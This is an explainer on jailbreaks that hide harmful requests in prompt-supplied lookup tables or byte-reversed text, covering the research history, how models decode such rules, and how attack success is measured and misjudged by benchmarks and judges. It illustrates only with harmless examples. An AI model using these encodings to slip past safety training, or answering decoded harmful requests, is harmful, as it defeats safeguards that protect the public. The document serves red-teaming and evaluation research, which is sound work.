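# Jailbreaks that make a language model decode a request before answering it: lookup tables and byte-order reversal

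## What are decoding-table and byte-order jailbreaks?

In decoding-table and byte-order jailbreaks, a user sends an AI language model a forbidden request in codes that nobody can read at a glance, along with a rule for turning the codes back into words. If the model decodes the request and answers it, a safeguard that would have stopped the plain version has failed. In a decoding-table jailbreak, the rule is a list in the prompt that matches each code to a letter, word or symbol. In a byte-order jailbreak, the rule is to rearrange the bytes, the small units in which computers store text, before reading them.

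A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It learns to do this in pretraining, on an enormous body of text taken largely from the internet, and picks up many abilities that nobody set out to teach it, such as reading some codes. Developers then train it further on a much smaller set of carefully chosen examples and human judgements, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Part of this later work is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Many services also add a classifier, a separate model that inspects prompts or answers and blocks those it judges harmful.

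A jailbreak is an attempt to get around these restrictions. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) define it as submitting an altered version of a prompt that the model has learned to refuse, hoping to get an on-topic answer to the original. The answer doesn't have to be accurate to count.

### A decoding table

If a prompt contains a table in which 41 = T, 07 = E and 19 = A, the sequence 41 07 19 reads TEA. If the table instead has 41 = S, the same sequence reads SEA. The table determines what each code means and can override a meaning the code already has. For example, 41 in hexadecimal, a base-16 system that uses the letters A to F as extra digits, is the code for A in ASCII, the standard numbering of letters and signs that most computers share.

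Cryptographers call this a substitution cipher, an encoding that replaces each symbol with another according to a fixed table. The best-known example is the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet; with a shift of three, TEA becomes WHD. Any introduction to codes explains the Caesar cipher, so it appears many times in a model's training data, which doesn't include a table that a user has just made up.

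The prompt contains both the encoded message and the table for decoding it, so unlike a spy's cipher, anyone who sees the whole prompt can decode the message. The encoding works only against a reader or filter that looks at the codes without applying the table.

### Byte order

A byte is eight bits, usually written as two hexadecimal digits. Byte order, or endianness, is the order in which a computer stores or reads the bytes of a piece of data. It matters because many numbers need more than one byte. The number 258, for instance, takes two, 01 and 02. Some machines store the more significant byte first, as 01 02, and others store it last, as 02 01. A program that reads the more significant byte first would interpret 02 01 as 513.

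The same rearrangement applied to text changes what the text spells. ASCII gives each letter one byte, so the word RAIN takes four.

| Operation | Bytes | Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 41 49 4E | RAIN |
| Full reversal | 4E 49 41 52 | NIAR |
| Swap within pairs | 41 52 4E 49 | ARNI |

A program reverses all four bytes when it reads a four-byte unit in the wrong order, and swaps the bytes within each pair when it makes the same mistake with two-byte units.

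Each operation undoes itself, so the same rule encodes and decodes the text. Full reversal of *n* bytes moves the byte in position *i* to position *n* + 1 − *i*, and a second reversal moves it back to *i*, so NIAR becomes RAIN again. Swapping within pairs exchanges positions 1 and 2, and positions 3 and 4, so repeating the swap turns ARNI back into RAIN. The operations do not undo each other. Fully reversing ARNI, for example, gives INRA rather than RAIN. Reversing the bytes is also different from reversing the written digits, since 5241494E read backwards digit by digit is E4941425, which spells nothing in ASCII.

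A decoding table replaces the symbols in a request without changing their order, and the prompt contains everything the model needs to decode them. A byte-order operation only rearranges the request's bytes, so the model has to put them back in order and then convert them to letters using its own knowledge of ASCII.

### From Base64 to made-up codes

People have used encodings against chatbots since at least July 2023, when Wei and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, could give harmful answers to requests written in Base64. Base64 is a standard way to write any data in 64 printable characters. It turns every three bytes into four characters, so TEA becomes VEVB. It is meant for transmitting data rather than hiding it, and it is common online, which is presumably how models learn it. Wei and colleagues thought safety training probably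 contained no such inputs. They used the term "mismatched generalisation" for cases where a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses this as its working explanation.

A month later, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) reported a broader trial in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*. They conversed with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in several ciphers and character codes, making eleven kinds of unsafe request in Chinese and English. When they made the requests about crime in plain language, neither model gave an unsafe answer. When they wrote English requests as ASCII codes, on average across the eleven kinds, 23.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies and 72.1% of GPT-4's were unsafe.

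Yuan and colleagues also tried something close to a decoding table. They made up a cipher by mapping the alphabet at random, so that no training text could have contained it, and the models could not use it even after ten or more demonstrations. They concluded that models understand a letter cipher mainly because they learned about it in pretraining. Had that conclusion held, a table invented by the user would not have worked.

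*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that models could follow ciphers the user had invented, including one whose mapping was supplied in the prompt, and that some models then gave harmful answers. A later version of Yuan and colleagues' paper tried to reconcile this result with its own earlier finding by suggesting that models could learn made-up substitutions of whole words, but not of single characters.

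By the autumn of 2025, models could also decode requests encoded one character at a time. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) tested a table that assigned characters to numbers. Three commercial models decoded it in 81% to 100% of trials, but they differed widely in how often they then complied. The comparison with 2023 is loose because the models and prompts were different, but it indicates that models can now read codes that aren't well known.

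Schwarz, an independent researcher, also named both transforms, calling lookup tables "Custom Decoding Table Provision" and byte-order reversal "Byte Order Induced Semantics". The paper sorts 41 "risk patterns" into seven classes by mechanism and tests 32 of the patterns on models. It places lookup tables under interpretive and structural manipulation, which covers prompts that exploit a model's tendency to find meaning in structure. It places byte-order reversal under modality bridging, with instructions hidden in images and sound, on the grounds that both involve raw data that become meaningful during processing. Base64 and simple letter shifts are in a separate class, obfuscation.

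Decoding tables and byte-order reversal could arguably both go under obfuscation, since a decoding table is a substitution cipher like the Caesar shift, and reversing bytes disguises a sentence in much the way Base64 does. Schwarz accepts that the classes overlap and that one prompt may combine several. Still, the separate entry for decoding tables captures a difference in where the encoded text gets its meaning. A filter can have a built-in Base64 decoder because Base64 is publicly defined, but a private table is defined only in the prompt that contains it.

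The byte-order entry covers any raw sequence of bytes that makes sense only after some reinterpretation, even if the bytes aren't reordered. Schwarz's benchmark for it asked models to explain a few bytes of machine code, not to recover a reordered sentence, so there is little evidence on reordered requests.

### The attacker, and the word "indirect"

All of this research assumes an attacker with limited access to the model. Wei and colleagues give the attacker only a chat window. The attacker can adjust each attempt after seeing the previous reply, but cannot see the model's parameters or training data, rewrite earlier messages, or change the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions an operator places before the conversation. Schwarz also assumes an outsider using a public interface. That outsider could in principle send images, but the tests used only text, with browsing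 and other tools switched off. NIST calls this "query access" and distinguishes it from control over the model or its training data.

Anyone with an account and some patience can attempt these jailbreaks, since encoding a sentence with a lookup table or by reversing its byte order takes no expertise. But an attacker using an account has to send the whole prompt, including the encoded request and the decoding rule, through the operator's systems. The operator is therefore well placed to inspect it before the model replies.

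These jailbreaks are indirect because the prompt never states the request in readable form. "Indirect" means something else in "indirect prompt injection". In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) used that term for attacks in which somebody plants instructions in material that an AI application is likely to retrieve, such as a web page or a document. The person using the application is then typically an unknowing victim. In a decoding-table jailbreak, the user is the attacker and types the codes into the prompt. NIST's definitions therefore make it a direct prompting attack, whatever the encoding, and NIST lists special encodings and character transformations among the known techniques for such attacks.

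A prompt injection can also use these encodings. For example, someone could put an instruction in a web page and encode it to disguise it, as in a jailbreak. The injection raises the question of whose instructions the model should follow, whereas in a jailbreak it is clear who is asking and the only question is whether the model should help.

### Decoding, recognising, deciding

Before a model gives a harmful answer to an encoded request, it has to decode the text, recognise what the text asks for, and decide whether to answer. These steps are easy to treat as one because a successful jailbreak includes all three and a reader sees only the final reply.

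In a harmless example, the codes spell NAME A RIVER. Decoding produces those letters. Recognising means understanding them as a request for the name of a river, not just as the solution to a puzzle. Deciding means choosing whether to reply with "the Danube" or a polite refusal. A model that only prints NAME A RIVER has decoded the text but has not complied with the request. Complying with a harmful request means giving the help requested.

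Experiments with related encodings show that these steps are separate. Yuan and colleagues had people check samples of 50 replies for whether they were natural and relevant to the question. In Morse code and the Caesar cipher, none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies met both criteria, while 86% and 94% of GPT-4's did, respectively. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore gave no harmful help through those two ciphers because it could not hold a conversation in them, not because of its safety training.

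A model can understand a request without decoding it perfectly. Handa and colleagues read model outputs and found that models often recovered only part of a sentence but still inferred its meaning. Counting only exact decodings as successes would class these trials as failures, even though the model understood the request.

Schwarz's test with a Base64-encoded, innocuous German sentence about wheat beer shows most clearly the difference between reading a text and acting on it. Three models received the same encoded sentence under two descriptions of the task. Under one description, they decoded it in all 300 trials and did nothing more. Under the other, they decoded it almost as reliably, but in 8% to 35% of trials, depending on the model, they did more than the decoding they had been asked for. The models could read the code practically equally well in both conditions, so that ability cannot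 account for the difference.

A model may refuse an encoded prompt because it has read the request and judged it harmful, or because a block of unexplained numbers looks suspicious. It may also report that it cannot make sense of the input. Only the first response shows that safety training has carried over to the encoded form. Therefore, in the decoding-table test, Schwarz counts a refusal only when the model first decodes the text correctly and then declines on grounds of safety or legality.

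## How does a language model decode text from a rule in the prompt?

Applying a table and reversing an order are different tasks. Call the encoded symbols x₁ to xₙ and the decoded symbols y₁ to yₙ. With a decoding table T,

yᵢ = T(xᵢ)

To write the symbol in position i, the model needs only the code in that position and its entry in the table. It could take the codes in any order, and a longer text makes no single lookup harder. With full reversal,

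yᵢ = xₙ₊₁₋ᵢ

Here the model must start from the last symbol and keep its place as it works backwards.

The two tasks also go wrong in different ways. If the model misreads a table entry, it gets that letter wrong wherever the code occurs, but the rest of the text is unaffected. In a reversal, the model can lose its place. If it skips the I when turning NIAR back into RAIN, it writes RAN, and because that is a real word, the output doesn't reveal the mistake. A skipped letter causes more errors when the rule swaps letters within pairs, because every later pair is misaligned. If the model drops the first letter of ARNI, it writes NRI instead of RAIN.

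### Tokens and letters

Both formulas treat the text as a row of separate symbols, but a model receives tokens. A token may contain several characters, and its boundaries may not match those of the codes. The model gets each token as one item from a fixed vocabulary, so it has to learn from training text which letters the token contains. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) traces many failures on letter-level tasks to tokenization.

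Models do learn to spell. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 single-token words, and both got more than 99% right. GPT-4 found it much harder to build a text from separate letters. When Hou and colleagues asked it to turn a text into a log of keystrokes, it succeeded 90% of the time, but it never reconstructed a text from such a log. GPT-5, a later model trained to reason at length, scored 99% on the first task and 100% on the second.

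Encoded text may be especially hard for a model to break into letters. Hou and colleagues tested how much information about letters they could extract from the activations of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They could extract the most from normal words and special symbols, less from misspelt words, and the least from random letters, which reversed or enciphered sentences resemble.

### Writing the steps out

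A model that answers immediately has to split the tokens, apply the rule and reassemble the letters without recording any intermediate result. If it writes the steps out, each step is small, and the model can read each result before producing the next. Given the bytes 54 48 47 49 4C, for example, it can list them in reverse as 4C 49 47 48 54, write a letter beside each, and join the letters into LIGHT. Reasoning models, which are trained to write long working before they answer, often write out the steps without being asked.

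In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) compared direct answers with letter-by-letter decoding. They gave GPT-4 single seven-letter words encoded with shift ciphers, which work like the Caesar cipher but with any shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 scored zero for most shifts when it answered directly, but averaged 32% when it decoded one letter per line.

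GPT-4 had to write out each letter to get this improvement. When Prabhakar and colleagues told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell back to roughly the level of direct answers, so extra computation alone did not explain the improvement. GPT-4 did an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters almost perfectly, which shows that it could do the arithmetic of shifting but had difficulty applying it to letters.

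One of Hou and colleagues' tasks resembles decoding with a lookup table. Their prompts supplied pairing rules for biological sequences, such as which DNA base goes with which, and the models had to apply them symbol by symbol. GPT-4 got 32% of the sequences exactly right using about 55 tokens per answer, while GPT-5 got 97% right using about 2,400. But a small reasoning model did best on the same task when it reasoned for about 2,000 tokens, and got worse when the researchers made it continue.

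### How small errors add up

Suppose a model decodes each symbol correctly with probability p, and that an error in one place makes an error elsewhere neither more nor less likely. The chance that it decodes all n symbols correctly is then pⁿ. For a text of 80 symbols, about the length of a sentence, this gives:

| Accuracy per symbol | Average number of errors | Chance of a perfect text |
|---|---|---|
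| 95% | 4 | 2% |
| 98% | 1.6 | 20% |
| 99% | 0.8 | 45% |
| 99.9% | 0.08 | 92% |

If researchers count only texts decoded without any errors, a small gain in accuracy can look like a new ability. A model that improves from 98% to 99.9% accuracy per symbol goes from usually failing to nearly always succeeding.

A model's wrong answers can be nearly right. On Morse code and the Caesar cipher, Hou and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave exactly the right answer only 40% of the time, but its answers had an average similarity of 0.96 to the correct ones. On this scale, 1 means identical, and each wrong, missing or extra character lowers the score. Since the exact answers score 1, the others must have averaged about 0.93. A reader can usually understand an English sentence with 7% of its letters wrong.

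Real errors are not independent, although the formula assumes they are. A model that misreads the table entry for E will get every E wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer texts. At the same average accuracy, the model therefore decodes more texts perfectly than the formula predicts. Models also correct some errors by guessing the likely wording.

### Guessing the likely text

McCoy and colleagues explain this guessing with Bayes' rule, which here says that

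P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate text fits the codes, and the second measures how likely that text is in general. With an exact rule, only one candidate fits, so the second factor should not matter. But a model applies the rule imperfectly, so several candidates remain possible, and the model tends to favor the one that is more likely in general. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models behave much as if they did this calculation, not that they literally carry it out.

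Suppose a model has decoded "a CU? of tea" and its reading of the code for the missing letter makes R three times as likely as P. If "a cup of tea" is a thousand times as common as "a cur of tea", the combined odds favour CUP by about 333 to 1. Choosing CUP corrects the misread code, but it would introduce an error if the writer had meant CUR.

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded likely text much more accurately than unlikely text. They gave it sentences in rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. It correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13% of sentences made of unlikely words in a scrambled order. In another test, they replaced one word in each sentence with a similar but implausible one before encoding it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the original word more often than the implausible one that was actually encoded, for example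 decoding "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own".

A fluent answer is poor evidence that a model has decoded the text. When GPT-4 had barely learned the rule, its answers had little to do with the encoded text. With a shift of 10, it sometimes produced famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's soliloquy. With a shift of 2, its answers included words from the instructions, and "This decision was influenced" came out as "This decryption was engineered".

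GPT-4 was also better at restoring word order when the original sentence was likely. When McCoy and colleagues reversed the order of the words in a sentence, GPT-4 restored 97% of the likely sentences and 53% of the unlikely ones. Restoring word order is easier than reversing bytes because each word stays intact.

Prabhakar and colleagues observed the same kind of correction in the written steps. They asked GPT-4 to decode 100 common words written in rot-13. For 55 of them, it got at least one letter wrong in its written steps but still gave the right word. The same happened with 19 of 100 nonsense strings. The written steps are therefore an unreliable record of how the model reached its answer.

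### Remembering a cipher and working it out

GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the cipher was. In McCoy and colleagues' tests, it decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1 and 3 are standard textbook examples, while a shift of 2 is rare online. A shift of 2 is no harder to apply, so someone who knew the general method would do about equally well on all three.

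Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 combined memory, a bias towards likely answers and a real but error-prone use of the method. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, its accuracy fell as the shift grew towards 12 and rose again towards 25, as one would expect if it counted through the alphabet in the shorter direction and made occasional mistakes. Accuracy jumped at 13, where counting takes longest, presumably because rot-13 is the most common shift online.

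With a newly invented table, the model can rely only on the other two. With byte reversal, it can use memorized ASCII codes but still has to reorder the bytes in the prompt.

Training for reasoning reduced these effects but did not remove them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 92% for the most likely texts to 47% for the least likely, and it used more tokens on the unlikely ones. It decoded likely texts equally well with a common shift of 13 and a rare shift of 12, but it decoded unlikely texts better with 13.

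### Do models use the rule at all?

Handa and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on CipherBench, a set of 240 harmless sentences in ten encodings. Average decode success was 35.95% for common encodings such as Base64, 21.53% for uncommon ones and 21.87% for novel ones the researchers devised. When they replaced the sentences' characters with random ones before encoding the text, decode success fell by an average of 78.82%. This must be a relative fall, since the original averages were well below 79%. The researchers inferred that the models relied heavily on the relationships between words rather than on an understanding of the decoding method.

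The fall in accuracy shows that likely text is easier to decode, but a model that follows the rule could show the same fall. Suppose a model applies the rule with 98% accuracy per symbol and corrects all its errors when the text is English. It would decode every English sentence but only about 20% of random texts of 80 symbols, because it would have nothing to guide its corrections. That fall of about 80% is close to the measured one. Handa and colleagues also found shorter texts easier to decode, as one would expect if a model makes occasional errors while applying a rule.

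The results for novel encodings also suggest that the models used the rules they were given. One novel encoding replaced words according to a list in the prompt, and another replaced letters with grid coordinates. Neither was in the cryptographic literature, so the models could hardly have learned them in training. Yet the models decoded these two about 31% of the time on average, weighting each equally, which is not far below the rate for common encodings. They decoded the third novel encoding, pictures of letters made from keyboard characters, only 3.80% of the time.

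A model that has to guess the rule may recover very little of the text. In *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn unfamiliar languages, GPT-5.1 received text in one of five languages, enciphered with an unknown letter substitution. It had some examples and word meanings, but it had no table and wasn't told the language. It scored below 5 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with the original text, which is close to chance. The models in Schwarz's test, which had the table, usually succeeded, but this contrast exaggerates the table's value because GPT-5.1 also had to identify the language.

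In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tried to separate guessing from use of the code. They replaced some tokens in worked examples and in the question that followed. In one condition, they always replaced a given token with the same substitute, so "school" might become "apple" throughout. In the other, they chose a new substitute at random each time. The unreplaced words gave the same clues in both conditions, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the consistency of the code.

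With 20 examples, consistent codes gave better results than random ones in 13 of 16 combinations of model and task. The gains were mostly modest. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, classified product reviews as positive or negative with 72.3% accuracy under a consistent code and 64.7% under a random one. The models had to work out the code from the examples, which is harder than reading it from a table.

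These gains show that models can pick up an arbitrary code from a prompt, but not that they decode it. If "today" always replaces "love", a model could learn that reviews containing "today" tend to be positive without recovering the original word. Fang and colleagues also found that the model's internal predictions shifted toward the substitutes as they recurred, but they describe this evidence of decoding as weak.

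### What models could do in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the best models could apply an unfamiliar letter code almost perfectly, at least to single words. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models repeatedly in the second half of August. Ten of its tests gave the model a rule and one encoded word, with no access to tools. One rule reversed the alphabet, so that A became Z, while others used a formula or changed the shift from letter to letter. To make guessing harder, the tests left out any surrounding sentence and could deliberately misspell the word, so a model that corrected the spelling would fail.

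GPT-5.5 got every answer right. Gemini 3.1 Pro and both versions of DeepSeek V4 scored 99%. Some smaller or older models still did very badly, with GPT-5.4 Mini at 11% and Command R+ at zero. Claude Fable 5 scored only 15%, but this may be a poor measure of its decoding. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues marked any answer with extra text wrong, and they report that Anthropic's models often added their reasoning despite instructions not to.

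If a model decodes 99% of eight-letter words perfectly and its errors are independent, it should decode roughly 90% of 80-letter sentences perfectly, not counting any help from guessing. GardenBench did not test texts of that length.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of reversal in 2026. In the closest earlier jailbreak tests, by Handa and colleagues, GPT-4o recovered 94% of requests in which each word was spelled backwards, and Llama 3.1 70B recovered only 14%. That encoding reverses one word at a time, whereas full byte reversal requires the model to keep its place across the entire message. GPT-5's success with keystroke logs suggests that recent models can keep track of a long sequence, but it doesn't show how reliably they can decode a byte-reversed sentence.

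## How are these jailbreaks evaluated, and what can the scores hide?

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in code and answers 12 of them. The jailbreak may be responsible for fewer than 12 of those answers, because the model might have answered some of the same requests if they had been written in plain language. Among the other 88, it may have recognised some as harmful, failed to read others, and refused the rest only because they looked odd. Researchers need three more sets of trials to tell these cases apart.

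### Four sets of trials

The full design puts harmful and harmless requests to the same model, each in plain and encoded form.

| Requests | Form | Explanation the trials can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Plain | The model answers such requests anyway |
| Harmful | Encoded | The model's refusals carry over fully to the code |
| Harmless | Plain | The model refuses harmless requests on these topics anyway |
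| Harmless | Encoded | The model cannot read the code, or refuses whatever is written in it |

Results from Handa and colleagues show why the harmful plain requests are needed as a plain-language control. Every prompt, plain or encoded, included a readable sentence that encouraged an unsafe answer. GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers to 50 plain requests but 20 when the same requests were written in a word-substitution code, so the encoded prompt caused the increase. Llama 3.1 8B, however, gave unsafe answers to 66% of the plain requests, and seven of the nine encodings lowered that rate. Without the control, those seven would look like partly successful jailbreaks.

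The harmless encoded requests are the benign control. If a model answers NAME A RIVER in code but refuses harmful requests in the same code, it can read the code and distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If it refuses both, its refusals are not evidence that it recognised harm.

The harmless plain requests are the baseline for the benign control. If a model refuses half of the harmless questions about locks or medicines in plain text and half of them in code, the encoding hasn't made it more cautious.

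The harmful and harmless requests should cover the same topics, or the model may be reacting to the subject rather than to the harm. They should also be about the same length, because longer texts are harder to decode.

### From counts to rates

For each trial, researchers record whether the model decoded the text and whether it then refused or complied. Suppose a model decodes 80 of 100 harmful encoded requests. Of those 80, it complies with 12, refuses 50, and only prints the decoded text of the other 18.

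| Measure | Calculation | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode success | Correct decodings ÷ all trials | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| Refusal rate | Refusals ÷ all trials | 50 ÷ 100 = 50% |
| Attack success rate | Answers judged harmful ÷ all trials | 12 ÷ 100 = 12% |
| Conditional compliance rate | Decoded and complied ÷ decoded | 12 ÷ 80 = 15% |

The attack success rate is how often a judge, usually another model but occasionally a person, decides that the target model complied. In this example, it matches how often the target model actually complied only because the judge makes no mistakes.

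An operator who wants to know how often a model gives harmful answers needs the attack success rate. The conditional compliance rate is the better guide to whether safety training carries over to encoded text. A second model that decodes only 20 of 100 requests and complies with 12 of them has the same attack success rate, 12%, but a conditional compliance rate of 60%. If it learned to decode all 100 and still complied at that rate, its attack success rate would rise to 60%.

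Conditional rates can mislead when two models decode different requests, for example if the weaker decoder manages only the short ones. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the models only on requests that both decoded.

With so few trials, chance alone can move any of these rates by several points. The Wilson interval gives the range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For an observed share p̂ in n trials:

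centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. For 12 of 100, the centre is 13.4% and the half-width 6.4 points, so the interval runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. For 12 of 80, it runs from 8.8% to 24.4%.

The more familiar formula, p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unreliable near 0% and 100%. GPT-5 gave no unsafe answers to Handa and colleagues' 50 requests in Base64. For this result, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, but 50 trials can't prove that the model never fails. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 7.1%.

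Both formulas assume independent trials, and neither accounts for mistakes by the judge. Ten attempts at each of ten requests provide less information about harmful requests in general than one attempt at each of 100.

Some researchers count a jailbreak as successful on a request if any of several attempts works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore succeeds on about 60% of requests if the attacker gets 90 attempts at each.

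Repeated attempts can produce successes even without a jailbreak. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, and it refused them all. When they collected 100 answers to each request, every request had at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and a stricter judge counted half of the requests as successes. The plain-language control therefore needs as many attempts as the encoded requests.

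### When attack success exceeds decode success

In several of Handa and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate was much higher than the decoding success rate, even though a model should have to decode a request before it can comply. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20b decoded 6% of requests that contained ASCII art (pictures of words made from keyboard characters), yet the judge marked 54% of its answers as unsafe. Gemini 1.5 Flash decoded 8% of requests with each word spelled backwards, but the judge marked 66% of its answers as unsafe.

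For gpt-oss-20b, the percentages amount to 3 decoded requests and 27 unsafe answers, so at least 24 of the unsafe answers came from trials that did not count as decoded. The share of decoded requests that received unsafe answers could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the published totals don't show which trials overlap. Dividing 27 by 3 would give an impossible 900%, because the 27 includes unsafe answers from trials that did not count as decoded.

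The totals are more useful when the model decodes most requests correctly. GPT-4o decoded 49 of 50 requests in the word-substitution code and gave 20 unsafe answers. At least 19 of those answers followed a correct decoding, so its compliance rate on correctly decoded requests was between 39% and 41%.

Partial decoding probably explains some of the excess. In an ASCII-art prompt, the pictures replace only some of the words, so a model can guess the missing words from the rest of the sentence. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first scored the tests in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* with a rule that could count a decoding as a failure because of one wrong word. When they corrected the rule, 328 results across two models changed from failure to success, and none changed the other way.

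The encouraging sentence may also have contributed. Handa and colleagues had a model tailor it to each harmful request, so it could reveal the request's subject to the target model even if that model had decoded nothing.

The judge, GPT-4o mini, is another possible cause. It was given each answer but not the request, so it could not check whether the answer was on topic. Three people reviewed 50 of its verdicts. Their agreement with it averaged 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with one another ranged from 0.76 to 0.84.

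Handa and colleagues attribute gpt-oss-20b's higher scores to its written reasoning, which contained harmful advice that the judge often marked as unsafe. The judge can't be marking the model's reasoning as unsafe in general, because it marked only 4% of the model's outputs that way when the requests were in plain language. But when a model has only partly decoded a request, its reasoning may include long guesses about the meaning, which would give the judge more text to mark as unsafe. Reading the 27 answers alongside the original requests could show whether this happened.

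### Judging the answers

A model that receives an encoded request may also encode its answer, and a judge that cannot read the answer cannot grade it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a study of a defence built by Anthropic, therefore decodes such answers before grading them. One model reads the original prompt and writes decoding instructions, copying out any private lookup table the prompt contains. Another model, which never sees the prompt, applies the instructions to the answer. It must not add, drop or correct anything, and it must leave plain English unchanged, since a model may refuse in English even when the prompt asks for an encoded answer. A model then grades the result.

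It is sensible to hide the prompt from the model that decodes the answer, because models tend to produce likely text. If that model had the prompt, it could turn a garbled answer into a fluent harmful one.

The grader then compares the decoded answer with a list of points that a model without safeguards typically covers. In Anthropic's public bug bounty, an answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the average score of such a model, a threshold that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) kept. Nine reports had successful answers to more than six of the ten target questions at that threshold, but none had more than five when answers had to match the unguarded model's detail. Participants also found ways to score points without getting much harmful help, mainly by making the question vaguer or drawing out long answers that happened to contain the right terms.

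The crudest evaluation method is keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if the answer only decodes the request. Nguyen and colleagues measured this problem using a related transformation, translation into languages with little training data. Keyword matching gave these attacks an average success rate of 96.0% across three models, while a judge that also considered how specific and convincing each answer was gave them 2.7%. When the researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models, Vicuna 7B, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

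Judges that read the whole answer also make mistakes, which vary with the kind of judge. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts with the majority votes of human labellers on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the task, from the HarmBench benchmark, caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were harmless. When three general-purpose chat models flagged an answer, they were right 81% to 94% of the time, but they caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers.

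Such errors can partly cancel out. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its judge against 600 human-labelled answers and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. If 13 of 100 answers were harmful, this judge would on average catch about 10 of them and wrongly flag about 2 harmless ones, for a total of 12, which is close to the true count. But if 50 were harmful, it would count about 39, and if none were, about 2.

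Judges make errors in both directions when an answer begins with a refusal. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, the judge disagreed with human labellers on 46 of 500 answers. In 43 of these, the model had refused and then added harmless text on the same subject, such as advice on prevention, and the judge marked the answer as unsafe. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* found judges making the opposite error, marking harmful answers as safe. Putting innocent-sounding text around harmful answers, without altering the answers themselves, reversed 57% to 100% of verdicts, depending on which chat model was the judge. Much of the effect came from an opening sentence of refusal.

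*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives the most pessimistic assessment. It used 6,642 human labels to test four judges on answers to several kinds of attack, none of which used a cipher. The judges' accuracy often fell almost to chance. But people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out ordinary refusals, which are easy to classify, so the finding applies to suspicious answers rather than to all the answers in a typical test.

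### What benchmarks and scanners score

HarmBench's test set has 400 harmful requests, and its classifier gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether each answer is harmful. It doesn't measure decoding.

StrongREJECT gives a graded score. The judge's instructions in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) ask whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then ask for ratings from 1 to 5 of how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is. The combined score is

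(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

A non-refusal rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales. An answer that only decodes the request should therefore score low, but the formula doesn't record whether the model decoded the request. It also doesn't measure whether a convincing answer is correct, which matters because jailbroken answers can be of poorer quality.

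*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluation methods with human labels. StrongREJECT and JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller criteria, consistently matched the human labels better than the other methods. HarmBench's classifier was also competitive.

JailbreakBench comes closest to supplying the four-cell design. It pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes, so researchers only need to add encoded versions of both sets. Attack studies usually use only the harmful set, which leaves them without a benign control.

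Scores from different benchmarks are not interchangeable, even when the model and the encoding are the same. Handa and colleagues tested GPT-4o with Base64 on 50 requests from AdvBench, an older collection, and on JailbreakBench. GPT-4o decoded nearly all the requests in both, but the attack success rate was 10% on AdvBench and 51% on JailbreakBench.

Automated scanners can report something different again. The open-source tool garak checks language models for weaknesses, using "probes" to send prompts and "detectors" to analyse the replies (*garak*, 2024). According to its documentation, the original encoding probes are meant to make the model "say an encoded payload". By default, the hidden text includes slurs and snippets of malicious web code.

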